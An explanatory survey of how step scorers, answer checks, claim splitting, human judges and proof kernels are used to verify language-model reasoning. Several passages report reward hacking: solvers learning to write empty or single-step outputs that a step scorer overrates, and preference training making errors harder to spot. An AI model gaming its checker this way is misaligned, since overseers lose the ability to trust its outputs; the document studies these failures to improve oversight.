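People can't read every line a model writes, so researchers train a second model to do the checking. For process supervision, people mark the steps in a sample of solutions as right or wrong, and the second model, called a step scorer (or process reward model), learns to predict their marks. An answer scorer (or outcome reward model) learns to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer. It needs no human marking if a program can compare each answer with a known one.

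Researchers often use these scorers for best-of-N selection. The solver writes N solutions to one problem, the scorer rates them, and the solution with the highest rating counts as the solver's answer. A step scorer first has to combine its ratings into one number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) multiplied the scorer's probabilities for each step to estimate the chance that every step is correct.

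Scoring a solution by multiplying its step ratings favors short solutions. Five steps rated 0.90 each give 0.59, while twenty steps rated 0.97 each give 0.54, so the shorter solution scores higher even though each of its steps is rated lower. Some scorers instead use the lowest step rating, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes, and the longer solution then scores higher.

### The first comparisons

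Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version of their model wrote many solutions to each problem and learned from those that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, so it received supervision on every step. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in solutions with correct final answers.

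| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Answer scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Answer scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

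The two versions gave about equally many wrong answers, but the one trained on final answers made more reasoning errors on the way to correct ones. The size of that difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent is the midpoint between 7.9 percent, which counts only faults that both raters marked, and 31.7 percent, which counts faults that either marked. The corresponding figures for the imitating model were lower, at 4.8 and 18.0 percent.

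One of the faulty solutions is to a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, which asks how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2, but it justified the second multiplication by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Because the final answer, 12, is correct, checking only the answer cannot reveal this error.

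Uesato and colleagues also found that their answer scorer had partly learned to check steps. Its ratings matched human marks on individual steps 85 percent of the time, but matched the answer labels it had trained on only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the solver to get high ratings from this scorer, the share of correct answers that contained a faulty step fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. They warn that this result may not hold for other tasks. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas a system scored on user satisfaction might gain from manipulating its users.

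In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger comparison on the harder MATH problems, using models built from GPT-4. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. To make the marking more useful, the researchers chose many solutions that had a wrong answer but a high rating from their current step scorer. The solver then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The step scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, and the answer scorer did so for 72.4 percent. A majority vote gave the right answer for 69.6 percent.

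The step scorer's lead of 29 problems could have come from its training data, since the two scorers learned from different solutions. The researchers therefore trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, using the large step scorer in place of the human markers. Marks on each step worked best, followed by the large scorer's verdicts on whole solutions and then checks of the final answer. Answer checking seems to have two weaknesses. It passes some bad reasoning and, like answer-based tutoring, it does not show where a wrong solution went wrong.

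OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, goes further, stating that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse. The experiments did not test this, because the step scorer only chose among finished solutions and the researchers deliberately did not train the solver further.

The advantage has also been much smaller with a stronger solver. In *SCAN* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics wrote eight solutions per problem. Majority voting alone gave the right answer on 87.3 percent of the MATH problems, and a scorer trained on OpenAI's human labels raised this to 87.6 percent. Across four test sets, the averages were 68.7 and 69.3 percent. The small number of solutions may be part of the reason, because Lightman and colleagues found that the step scorer's lead grew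 as they added more.

### Why training moved to checkable answers

Developers now commonly train models on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes it as "check the destination, skip the path". Nobody has to label steps, and the model cannot raise its score by exploiting flaws in a second neural network that grades it. The check can still fail in simpler ways. For instance, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a program may reject a correct answer because of its format.

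In one widely used version, the solver writes a group of solutions to each problem, the program gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the solutions score the same, the rewards give the solver nothing to learn from. With G solutions that each have a chance p of being right, this happens with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

In a group of eight attempts, the probability that all fail is under 1 percent when the solver gets half its attempts right, but 85 percent when it gets one in fifty right. So with this method the solver learns least from the hardest problems. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward on 45.6 percent of MATH problems before training and on 39.9 percent after one pass through them.

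When a solution earns a reward, every line in it gets the same credit, including any faulty ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this encourages solvers to guess an answer and check that it fits, since deriving it earns the same reward, but the study did not vary the training to test this. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states its main finding in its title. One of its tests is whether another model can deduce the same answer from only the question and the written reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that whether a right answer with flawed steps counts as a mistake depends on what the designer wanted to reward.

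### How solvers exploit a step scorer

Rewarding steps may not solve both problems, because a learned scorer makes mistakes and training pushes the solver towards whatever the scorer overrates. When Agrawal and colleagues trained their small model on step scores alone, it solved 31.2 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.1 percent after training on answers. In another comparison, where hardly any final answers were right, the scorer used in training gave the model's solutions an average of 0.51, while a different scorer gave them 0.03. Training on step scores did much less harm to a model with 7 billion parameters, which solved 92.0 percent of GSM8K problems afterwards, compared with 92.3 percent after training on answers.

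A solver can also change the size of its steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), solvers trained against one scorer began giving empty or nonsensical responses that the scorer rated highly. Against a second scorer, the solver learned to write one step and stop, and against a third it put the whole solution into a single long step. A solution with one step has only one rating that could be low. A solver that decides where its own steps end can therefore avoid the fine-grained checking its trainers wanted, whereas students who game a tutor's feedback cannot change where the steps are divided.

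Agrawal and colleagues address this by using the answer check whenever it separates good solutions from bad, and step scores only when every solution in the group is wrong. Their method raised the small model's average over six test sets from 24.8 to 27.8 percent, though most of the gain came from a single set of competition problems. Another method, which used only answers, scored higher on MATH-500, at 44.4 percent against 41.6.

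### Step rewards from a list of correct steps

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) got the opposite result with an even smaller model, which had half a billion parameters. They trained it on GSM8K with five mixtures of step and answer rewards.

| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Correct test answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
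| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The step rewards came from a program that compared the model's calculations with those in a reference solution, so there was no learned scorer to exploit. Like a step-based tutor, the program had the correct steps in advance. This probably explains much of the difference from Agrawal and colleagues' result, but it limits the method to problems that somebody has already solved. The 10 percent mixture did worse than answers alone, perhaps because the two rewards conflicted, as Palandye and colleagues suggest, or because of ordinary variation between training runs.

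Better answers did not mean better reasoning. The researchers examined solutions to 45 questions more closely and found a valid chain of reasoning in only 22 percent of those from the model trained purely on steps, compared with 40 percent for the model trained on answers alone and 60 percent for the one trained on the 90–10 mixture. The paper's abstract credits step rewards with more valid steps, but in this sample the reverse was true of the model trained purely on steps. That model earned credit for each matching calculation whether or not the whole solution was coherent, and it wrote long solutions that sometimes contradicted themselves. The sample is small, but a checker that approves steps one at a time could miss the same kind of fault.

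### Finer checks or more candidates

Checking also costs computing time that could go into writing more solutions. Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, describe this trade-off with a formula for the number of candidate solutions:

N(g) = C / (C_gen + c₀ + c₁·g)

C is the total compute budget, C_gen is the compute needed to write one solution, and c₀ is the compute needed to check its answer. The grain g runs from 0, when only the answer is checked, to 1, when every step is checked, and c₁ is the extra compute needed to check every step. Krasniqi and colleagues assume that finer checks are more accurate, so a larger g means better choices among fewer candidate solutions.

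Suppose 1,000 units of compute are available, writing a solution takes 10, checking its answer takes 1, and checking every step takes 9 more. That is enough for 90 candidates with answer checks, 64 with checks on every second step, or 50 with checks on every step. If each solution to a hard problem has a 2 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 84 percent with 90 candidates and 64 percent with 50. An answer scorer that finds a right candidate in 60 percent of the cases where one exists would solve the problem half the time. A step scorer would need to find one in 79 percent of such cases to match it.

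With five times the budget, both methods almost always produce a right candidate, so the step scorer needs to be only slightly better at choosing. This supports Krasniqi and colleagues' conclusion that larger budgets favor finer checks. They also conclude that harder problems favor them, but the formula alone doesn't show this. Having fewer candidates does the most harm when right ones are rare, so step scoring would have to improve the choice by even more on those problems.

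Their experiments compared an answer scorer with a step scorer on MATH-500 at equal budgets:

| Problems and budget | Answer scorer | Step scorer | Grain adapted to each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, low | 88.3% | 85.7% | 88.1% |
| Easy, high | 89.7% | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| Hard, low | 41.2% | 43.8% | 45.3% |
| Hard, high | 55.4% | 63.1% | 65.9% |

Step scoring did better on hard problems, especially when the budget was high. Krasniqi and colleagues write that it also did better on easy problems at the high budget, but their figures show it 2.3 points behind. The easy problems also cast doubt on the assumption that finer checks are more accurate. A single attempt at an easy problem was right more than 70 percent of the time, so even four independent attempts would almost always include a right one. The step scorer must therefore have fallen behind mainly because it chose poorly among the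 solutions, not because it had too few right ones to choose from. The two scorers were also different models, so grain size may not explain the difference in their results.

The adaptive method estimates each problem's difficulty before choosing how finely to check the solution. Across all of MATH-500, it solved 78.5 percent of the problems, compared with 76.1 percent for step scoring and 73.8 percent for answer scoring. On the AIME competition, it solved 36.7 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for step scoring, a difference of one problem out of 30.

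Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, had run fuller tests of checking every few steps. Their program scores partial solutions, drops the weaker ones and lets the solver continue the rest. They varied how many steps the solver wrote between checks. A strong solver did best on MATH-500 with a check every third step, scoring about 4 points higher than with a check at every step. A weaker solver needed a check at every step. Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on the still harder AIME problems, less frequent checks often did better.

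Coarser checks worked better with larger budgets in these experiments, the reverse of what Krasniqi and colleagues concluded. Chen and colleagues argue that a large budget lets the solver explore many partial solutions at once, so carrying some bad ones further does less harm. Each result may hold for its own search method, but together they don't establish a general rule about budgets. Chen and colleagues also found that, with enough computing time, a larger scorer used at every second step beat a smaller scorer used at every step.

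### When the checker is weaker than the solver

Palandye and colleagues' program had a correct solution to compare with, as a tutor does, and so did the people who marked steps for Uesato and colleagues. A checker that is less able than the solver often doesn't have a correct solution to use.

Such a checker tends to accept too much, according to research reviewed in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own example, a model with 8 billion parameters checked a solution to a word problem about bandages. The solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, but the correct result is x + 59. The checker needed to redo the calculation, but it repeated the error in its explanation and passed the step. In another case, it rejected a correct calculation of an area because it thought the diagram did not make clear which side was the length.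 The steps were already small enough for school arithmetic, so splitting them further would probably not have helped.

Zhou and colleagues made a checker stricter by adjusting its internal activity at the points where it moved from one step to the next. It then caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions, and making it more lenient had the opposite effect. They got better results by first estimating whether each solution was correct and then choosing which way to adjust the checker. They also cite evidence that recent general-purpose models find faulty steps better than much larger models trained specifically to score steps, which suggests that general ability matters more than special training.

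## How finely to split an answer for the person or model that checks it

The step scorers used in process supervision judge a solution line by line, as the solver wrote it. An answer can also be split into new pieces that suit whoever checks it. Fact-checking researchers routinely have one language model split a claim into parts and a second model, the verifier, judge each part, often after searching for evidence.

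*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from a model's summary of an interview. According to one sentence in the summary, some airlines call weather and labor problems beyond their control, and experts disagree. The sentence contains four claims: what the airlines think about weather and about labor, and what the experts think about each. One is false, because the expert in the interview accepts that airlines can't control the weather and objects only to the excuse about labor. A verifier could easily pass the whole sentence because it sounds about right, but a verifier given only the false claim has just one thing to look up.

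To combine the verdicts, researchers usually count a claim as true only if all its parts are true. Tang and colleagues found that splitting under this rule barely helped. GPT-4's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, rose from 75.3 to 75.6 percent. The changes for seven smaller checkers ranged from −3.3 to +1.2 points. Splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive.

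### Atomicity and the verifier's preferred size

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, suspected that splitting gives uneven results because verifiers differ in the size of claim that suits them. They measure size by atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of separate facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. Lu and colleagues also assign −1 to partly trivial fragments, such as "String exists", which comes from splitting the statement that *The String* is a collection of poetry.

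What counts as one fact is a matter of judgement. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compares how people and ChatGPT split 277 sentences into claims. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences, with ChatGPT producing more than the people for 48 and fewer for 18.

Lu and colleagues took single facts from biographies written by ChatGPT and by Perplexity AI, a chatbot that cites web sources, and merged them in pairs to make claims with up to sixteen facts. They then measured each verifier's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". A verifier that puts 0.9 on true and 0.1 on false has a confidence of 0.8.

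Like the beginners and prepared students in the physics experiments, the verifiers did not all need steps of the same size. With retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was most confident about single facts, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama about claims with two facts, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained for fact-checking about claims with four. These results measure confidence rather than accuracy, but the two were closely correlated across the test conditions (r = 0.88).

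Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split each piece of the claim. When it chooses to split one, a language model divides the piece into two halves with about the same amount of information, and the verifier reports its confidence in each. The network's reward is the average confidence in the halves minus the confidence in the original piece. It works through the larger pieces first and stops when it chooses not to split any of them. This reward doesn't require anyone to label the new pieces as true or false, but the network can also increase it by making the verifier more confident without making it more accurate.

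In one example, two sentences say that the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini retired in 1996, took up fashion and fragrance design, and set up a foundation. Three fixed splitting methods cut the passage into seven, eight and eleven parts. The learned policy, trained for a verifier without retrieved evidence, kept the two sentences whole.

### Where the gain of 0.12 comes from

Lu and colleagues report that the learned policy raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. This average covers only claims from Perplexity AI with two or four facts, although they describe it in their abstract as an average over verifiers, datasets and claim sizes. The table shows their published results averaged over three setups of the Llama 3 verifier. The fixed methods are four hand-written splitting procedures.

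| Source and size of claim | Fixed methods | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity AI, two facts | 0.34 | 0.51 | +0.17 |
| Perplexity AI, four facts | 0.43 | 0.52 | +0.09 |
| ChatGPT, two facts | 0.65 | 0.63 | −0.03 |
| ChatGPT, four facts | 0.83 | 0.64 | −0.20 |

The average gain across all four rows is only about 0.01. Lu and colleagues describe the change on ChatGPT's claims as a negligible improvement, but for claims with four facts it was a large loss. They suggest the verifier was too weak for ChatGPT's claims, which were more complex and less well grounded.

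The individual results suggest another explanation. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, six of the eight results for fixed methods without retrieved evidence are exactly 0.835. On Perplexity AI's, five of the eight are exactly 0.392. Different splitting methods are unlikely to produce identical scores unless the verifier gives every claim the same verdict. That verdict was almost certainly "false", because under the all-parts rule each extra part gives the verifier another chance to reject the claim. Rejecting every claim would produce these scores if 83.5 percent of ChatGPT's claims and 39.2 percent of Perplexity AI's were false. The learned policy seems to have led the verifier to accept more claims, which raised scores for Perplexity AI, the more reliable source, and lowered them for ChatGPT.

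*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that fits this reading. Its implementation of the learned policy produced only 1.66 parts on average. With that policy, the verifier approved 94 percent of the supported long answers from a Microsoft chatbot but caught only 8 percent of the unsupported ones. An unsupported answer usually mixes true and false statements, and Magomere and colleagues argue that a search on the whole mixture is unlikely to find evidence against the false ones.

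A fixed method that split very finely, making 22.9 parts on average, did no better than the learned policy. Its overall score was 65.5 (macro-F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms), compared with 65.9. Magomere and colleagues' method made 8.1 parts and scored 71.8. The intermediate size may not fully explain the higher score, because they also trained their splitter to write clearer parts, and the learned policy used a different verifier. On the long chatbot answers, even their method had a balanced accuracy of only 55.5 percent, where guessing would give 50.

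### How errors build up over many checks

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects each sound step with probability a, and its mistakes are independent. If one rejection is enough to reject the whole argument, a sound argument with n steps passes with probability

(1 − a)ⁿ

If the checker wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound steps (a = 0.02), a sound 10-step argument passes 82 percent of the time and a sound 50-step argument passes 36 percent of the time. For a sound 50-step argument to pass 90 percent of the time, the checker can wrongly reject no more than about one sound step in 500 (a ≤ 1 − 0.9^(1/50) ≈ 0.002).

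An error rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is per step or per solution. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports a false-reject rate of 11.4 percent for a step-by-step checker on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions. If the rate is per step, only 30 percent of sound ten-step arguments would pass. If it is per ten-step solution, the checker would wrongly reject about 1.2 percent of sound steps, and 55 percent of sound 50-step arguments would pass.

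The checker can also accept a false step, with probability b. An argument with exactly one false step then passes with probability b(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹. A sound argument passes with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so it is (1 − a)/b times as likely to pass as the flawed one, however many steps there are. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.2, the ratio is 4.9. A pass is therefore equally good evidence for a long argument and a short one, but passes become rare as arguments get longer.

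Rejections become less informative as the number of steps grows. With the same error rates and ten steps, the checker rejects 83 percent of flawed arguments and 18 percent of sound ones, so a rejection is a strong warning. With 50 steps, it rejects 93 percent of flawed arguments but also 64 percent of sound ones, so it can look strict even though a rejection is only weak evidence of a flaw.

Splitting can still reduce wrong rejections if it makes each check easier, but only when the error rate per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps grows. With ten steps and an error rate of a = 0.02, a sound argument passes 82 percent of the time. If each step is cut into five, the argument passes 61 percent of the time when the error rate halves to 0.01, 82 percent when it falls to a fifth, 0.004, and 96 percent when it falls to 0.0008.

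There is a limit to how far the error rate can fall, because some mistakes have nothing to do with the size of the step. A checker can misread a symbol in a one-line sum, or copy a wrong total from the solution it is checking, as the model in the bandage problem did. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a sound step containing s inferences with probability 0.002 + 0.0005s². The first term stands for slips that can happen at any size, and the second for difficulty, which grows quickly as steps get bigger. An argument with 60 inferences then gives these results:

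| Inferences per step | Number of steps | Chance of rejecting a sound step | Chance that a sound argument passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.25% | 86% |
| 2 | 30 | 0.4% | 89% |
| 4 | 15 | 1.0% | 86% |
| 12 | 5 | 7.4% | 68% |

The best size is close to the square root of 0.002/0.0005, which is 2. The second term is larger for a checker who knows less about the subject, so that checker needs smaller steps. A checker who makes more careless slips does better with fewer, larger steps. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern would explain why some of Lu and colleagues' verifiers did best when they checked more than one fact at a time.

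Real mistakes are not fully independent. A checker who misunderstands a concept may reject every step that uses it. Wrong rejections then cluster in a few arguments, so a larger share of sound arguments passes than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where the checker either accepts every step of a sound argument or rejects them all, 98 percent of sound arguments would pass at any length.

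Checking rejected steps again helps only if the second check can come out differently. If an argument fails only when two independent checks reject the same step, the chance of rejecting a sound step (a) falls from 0.02 to 0.0004, and 98 percent of sound 50-step arguments pass. But a false step has two chances to get through, so the chance of accepting it (b) rises from 0.2 to 0.36.

An average could also replace the all-parts rule. For long answers, Magomere and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores and accepted an answer if the mean was above 0.5. The harmonic mean gives great weight to low scores. If 29 parts score 1.00 and one scores 0.05, the mean is 0.61 and the answer passes, but if the low score is 0.01, the mean is 0.23 and the answer fails. When they tried a verifier that tends to give extreme scores, it rejected too many of the long answers, which averaged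 more than 30 parts.

### What a part loses when it stands alone

The arithmetic assumes that the parts together mean the same as the whole, which is often untrue. One of the sentences about Sabatini says that her foundation supports education and sports programs in Argentina. The method that made eleven parts split this into three statements: the foundation supports children's education, it supports sports programs, and it operates in Argentina. If the foundation had an office in Buenos Aires but paid only for programs in Uruguay, all three statements would pass, although the original sentence would be false. No verifier could catch this from the parts, because none of them links the programs to Argentina.

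*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth. It adds that a split can preserve truth and still lose what a reader would infer from the claim. A sentence can mislead even when every fact in it is correct, and checking the facts separately won't reveal that.

The loss can be large. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had models check claims by looking for evidence on who, what, when, where, why and how. A model can find support for each of these in a different document, even though the documents describe different events. On FEVER, a set of short claims to check against Wikipedia, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was 88.7 percent accurate when it judged claims directly, but only 61.1 percent accurate when it used this method.

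Dey and Collomosse then added a step in which the model compared the evidence it had found with the whole claim, which raised the Gemma model's accuracy to 78.7 percent. Splitting had lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the extra step recovered 53.2 percent of the total loss in those ten. This suggests that much of the loss came from judging the parts out of context. For the study's Llama model, splitting also had a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. It raised the share of "supported" verdicts whose cited evidence did support the claim, from 30 to 73 percent in one dataset.

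Each part also needs its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours about breaking news into 1,169 parts. People labelled each part as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news reports that settled it. A language model given only the whole rumour and all the evidence scored 0.56 (macro-F1). When it was also given the parts and their labels, with all the evidence repeated after each part, it scored 0.59, which was not reliably better. When each part was followed by only the relevant sentences instead, it scored 0.63.

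Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when the evidence matches the parts. But the model that scored 0.63 was also given human labels showing which parts were true. With the same matched evidence and no labels, it scored 0.55, slightly below the model that wasn't given the parts. In practice, another model would have to label the parts, and its mistakes would carry over into the final verdict. With predicted labels, the score was about 0.60 when the evidence matched the parts and 0.43 when it was repeated.

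The kind of mistake also affected the final verdicts. One of the two models that predicted labels was much worse at judging parts, scoring 46 against the other's 57, but it labeled 35 percent of them "unverified". With matched evidence, its labels led to final verdicts almost as good as the better model's. A checker that can leave a part undecided may therefore do less harm than one that has to call each part true or false.

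### People checking school mathematics

Splitting a solution into steps should carry less risk when a person reads it in order, because the reader keeps its context. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested how the display of the steps affects how well people find mistakes. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and dropped four whose response times suggested guessing or distraction. Each of the other 125 saw ten solutions to school mathematics problems, each four to seven steps long, in one of four formats. They decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

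The plain format was ordinary text. A second format showed the text one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth. A third turned each step into a line of simplified computer code, and a fourth drew the steps as a diagram of connected boxes. The last three also put the problem beside the solution, summarized its key quantities, and gave each quantity its own color.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
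|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did reliably better than plain text on verdicts and on locating the error. They did not differ reliably from one another on verdicts, and none was reliably faster than plain text. The paper reports the same test statistic for verdicts, location and time, which must be wrong for at least two of them, so the overall tests are less trustworthy than the comparisons between pairs of formats.

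Each participant saw nine faulty solutions and one correct one. Someone who marked everything wrong would have scored 90 percent, more than any group did. So we can't tell from the verdicts whether the interactive formats made people better at telling good solutions from bad or just more suspicious. Locating the faulty step is a much better test, because a suspicious reader still has to choose among several steps. People using the diagram scored 19 points higher on this than people reading plain text. But each format had only about 31 participants, who each judged one correct solution, and that is too few to estimate how often people reject sound work, the error that matters most in a long argument.

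The nine faulty solutions each contained a different type of error: a wrong calculation, count, unit conversion, operator or formula, a wrong number taken from the problem, a missing step, a contradiction, or an invented fact. Accuracy was usually higher with the interactive formats, but the difference between formats was not reliable for any type. Zhou and colleagues infer that the benefit does not depend on the type of error. There are too few judgements to support this, again only about 31 of each type per format, so a real difference of ten points would usually go undetected.

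### Display and step size

All four formats presented the same reasoning, so the experiment didn't vary the size of the steps. It also didn't isolate the effect of showing steps one at a time, because the summaries, colors and layout changed along with it. Zhou and colleagues describe the code format as the exception to showing one step at a time, yet people did about as well with it as with the interactive text. The features that the interactive formats shared may have been enough to help people, perhaps because they no longer had to search the problem for each number.

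Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, varied how the reasoning was organised. Fifty people judged GPT-5's answers to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. The six formats included a bare answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. Lim and colleagues used only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, and inserted a single error into some solutions.

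People preferred the plans and subproblems but checked plain step-by-step reasoning better. With plain reasoning, they located 95.5 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged only 7.7 percent of the correct solutions, the best result on both measures. With the formats they preferred, they raised more false alarms, and they trusted the reasoning highly but were little willing to check it. Plain text was the worst format for Zhou and colleagues' participants and the best for Lim and colleagues', but Lim and colleagues displayed every format as separate steps in one interface, which gave their plain version some of the structure that Zhou and colleagues' text lacked.

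Even the 7.7 percent would be a problem for long arguments. The solutions averaged about four steps, so if the false alarms were independent, people wrongly rejected about 2 percent of sound steps. At that rate, only a little over a third of sound 50-step arguments would pass.

### Judges who could have solved the problem

Zhou and colleagues' participants had all taken mathematics beyond high school, while the problems were written for roughly grades 3 to 8. The researchers defend this by comparing the participants to programmers who review someone else's code. The comparison is fair for checking for slips, but a judge who can work out the answer can compare the solution with it, much as a tutor does. The experiment doesn't show what display would help a judge who can't work out the answer.

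*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems, at the level of American high-school competitions. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether answers were correct, seeing only the answer for some problems and also a model's written reasoning for others. They were right 83.6 percent of the time without the reasoning and 80.9 percent with it. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the results give no sign that the reasoning helped people who could already judge the answers well.

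Seeing the reasoning did help weaker judges. Three language models that had to respond immediately were right 55 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 85 percent when they also saw the reasoning. Some of this gain is an artefact, because Zhu and colleagues chose the problems so that about half of these immediate verdicts would be wrong. When the models could think briefly before responding, the reasoning raised their accuracy from 85 to 91 percent.

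Zhu and colleagues had models rewrite reasoning in various styles, including one with a single small action in each step, but the model judges got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, it helped to compare the solution with other attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed. This gave the judges information that the original reasoning did not contain, no matter how finely it was split.

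Training on people's preferences can make errors harder to see. Zhu and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter model through its training on grade-school problems. Judges decided whether to accept each answer before reading the reasoning, then read it. Of the wrong answers they had accepted, they then caught 72 percent of those written before the model's preference training and 60 percent of those written after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing had removed cues that something was wrong.

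A correct verdict is also weak evidence that the judge understood the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on overseeing stronger models records whether judges reject a flawed solution, but not whether they found the real flaw. A judge who rejects a proof because of its awkward notation gets the same credit as one who finds the false step, but will do worse when a flawed proof has good notation. Recchia and colleagues therefore assembled difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with solutions in which experts had confirmed the reasoning or marked the errors. Researchers could use such solutions to test step size by giving judges the same solution in larger or smaller steps, keeping the display fixed, and counting how often they find the marked error.

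## Computer-checked proofs

A language model that checks a solution can misread even a one-line sum, so cutting the solution into smaller steps doesn't fully remove the risk that errors build up. Mathematicians can avoid this risk with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows fixed rules. It doesn't have to find or understand the proof, yet it can reliably check work far beyond what its users could check by hand.

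### What the kernel does

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice this takes a computer because there are so many steps. The proof assistant most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

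A Lean user first states the theorem in Lean's formal language. The proof usually consists of short commands, such as those that start an induction or simplify an expression. Lean expands these commands into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. The kernel's rules are simple. For example, given a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q, it accepts Q. It accepts a claim about all natural numbers if the claim holds for zero and carries over from each number to the next. It can also replace a symbol with its definition and calculate.

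Only the kernel has to be correct. The course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that the software searching for a proof can take a terrible route or contain a bug, but it can't create a false theorem, because the kernel checks the finished proof against the original goal. This check is the same whether the proof comes from a careful mathematician or an AI system optimized for approval. Designers also keep kernels short. According to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines, so people can check it by hand.

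### One line of algebra at the kernel's grain

A mathematician can prove in one line that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a = m + m and b = n + n, then a + b = (m + n) + (m + n).

That line assumes that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, which the kernel can't take for granted. In the definitions that the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives, a natural number is either zero or the successor S(n) of another natural number n, and addition has two rules:

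x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Everything else about addition needs a proof. With a law for regrouping sums and a law for swapping their terms, the mathematician's line takes five replacements:

| Expression | Law that gives it |
|---|---|
| (m + m) + (n + n) | Starting point |
| m + (m + (n + n)) | Regrouping |
| m + ((m + n) + n) | Regrouping |
| m + ((n + m) + n) | Swapping |
| m + (n + (m + n)) | Regrouping |
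| (m + n) + (m + n) | Regrouping |

The regrouping law, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), needs an induction on z. If z is 0, both sides reduce to x + y by the first rule. If the law holds for z, it also holds for the next number:

(x + y) + S(z) = S((x + y) + z) = S(x + (y + z)) = x + S(y + z) = x + (y + S(z))

The second equality uses the assumption about z, and the other three use the second rule of addition. That makes six replacements, counting the two for z = 0. Proving the swapping law requires proving two smaller laws first.

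| What the kernel has to check | Replacements | Inductions |
|---|---|---|
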